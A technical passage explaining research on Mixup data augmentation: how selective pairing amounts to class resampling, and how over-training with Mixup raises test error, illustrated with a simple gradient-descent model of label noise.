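Some variants of Mixup choose their pairs by class or by the source of the data, and have improved accuracy on test data that differ systematically from the training data. Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad showed in 2023 that part of this gain comes from how the pairs are chosen, not from mixing them. Suppose 90% of the training examples are cats and 10% are dogs, and every pair must contain one of each. Half of the images in these pairs are dogs, so the network trains on balanced classes. If the test set is more balanced than the training set, this would improve accuracy even without mixing.

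The effect also occurs with more than two classes. If three classes make up 80%, 10% and 10% of the data, drawing the first image at random and its partner from the other two classes in proportion to their shares reduces the largest class's share to 49%.

Teney and colleagues found that such resampling accounts for much of the improvement from selective mixup, though combining resampling with mixing could do better. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) overstates this finding by equating the two methods. Ordinary Mixup chooses its pairs at random and leaves the class shares unchanged, so resampling can't explain its gains. But a method that selects its pairs should be compared with training on the same selection without blending.

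### Training for too long

The accuracy gain can shrink or disappear if Mixup training continues long enough. In *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without cropping or flipping for up to 1,600 passes, with ten runs for each training length. With Mixup, test error began to rise after about 200 passes, although the training loss kept falling. Standard training showed no such rise. Mixup was more accurate than standard training for about the first 400 passes.

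The rise came sooner with less data. Ordinary augmentation (cropping and flipping) delayed it considerably, but it still appeared in runs of up to 7,000 passes over a tenth of CIFAR-10. Adding the ordinary loss, as RegMixup does, also delayed the rise but didn't prevent it when the Mixup loss had a weight of 0.1.

Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to wrong labels on the blends. They call a blend's label noisy if the class with the larger share differs from the blend's true class, and they give a lower bound on the probability of this. As stated, the bound fails in the same way as the one from Bouniot and colleagues, because it can be positive for a blend whose label is right. It holds if one draws the blend's class at random in proportion to its mixed label.

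Their analysis of training over time uses linear regression on fixed features. Along one direction, let $\theta^*$ be the best weight for the true labels and $\theta_{\text{noise}}$ the shift that the label errors cause. Gradient descent from zero gives

$$\theta_t=(1-e^{-ct})(\theta^*+\theta_{\text{noise}}),$$

where $c$ sets the speed of learning. With $\theta^*=1$ and $\theta_{\text{noise}}=0.5$, the weight passes the correct value on its way to 1.5, so the error falls and then rises. With $\theta_{\text{noise}}=-0.5$, the weight approaches 0.5 from below and the error only falls. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound that falls and then rises, which allows a U-shaped error curve but doesn't guarantee one.

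Experiments further support the explanation. Switching from Mixup to standard training at a suitable time avoided the loss of accuracy, while switching too early lost some of the benefit. Zou, Cao and colleagues also found that a ResNet-18 did better when they turned Mixup off after 125 of 200 iterations than when they kept it on. Their theory predicts this too, since in their model the network learns the rare features early and keeps them. Neither group's explanation requires the final network to be a good minimiser of the Mixup loss, so the gain is weak evidence about whether the network has the slopes of such a minimiser.

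Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested the over-trained networks on other images. Accuracy fell on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two newer collections of ordinary photographs, as it had on the original test set, but it kept rising on CIFAR-10 images with strong Gaussian noise. The networks got better at handling random pixel changes while losing accuracy on clean photographs, so accuracy on ordinary test images is a poor guide to smoothness, even within a single training run.
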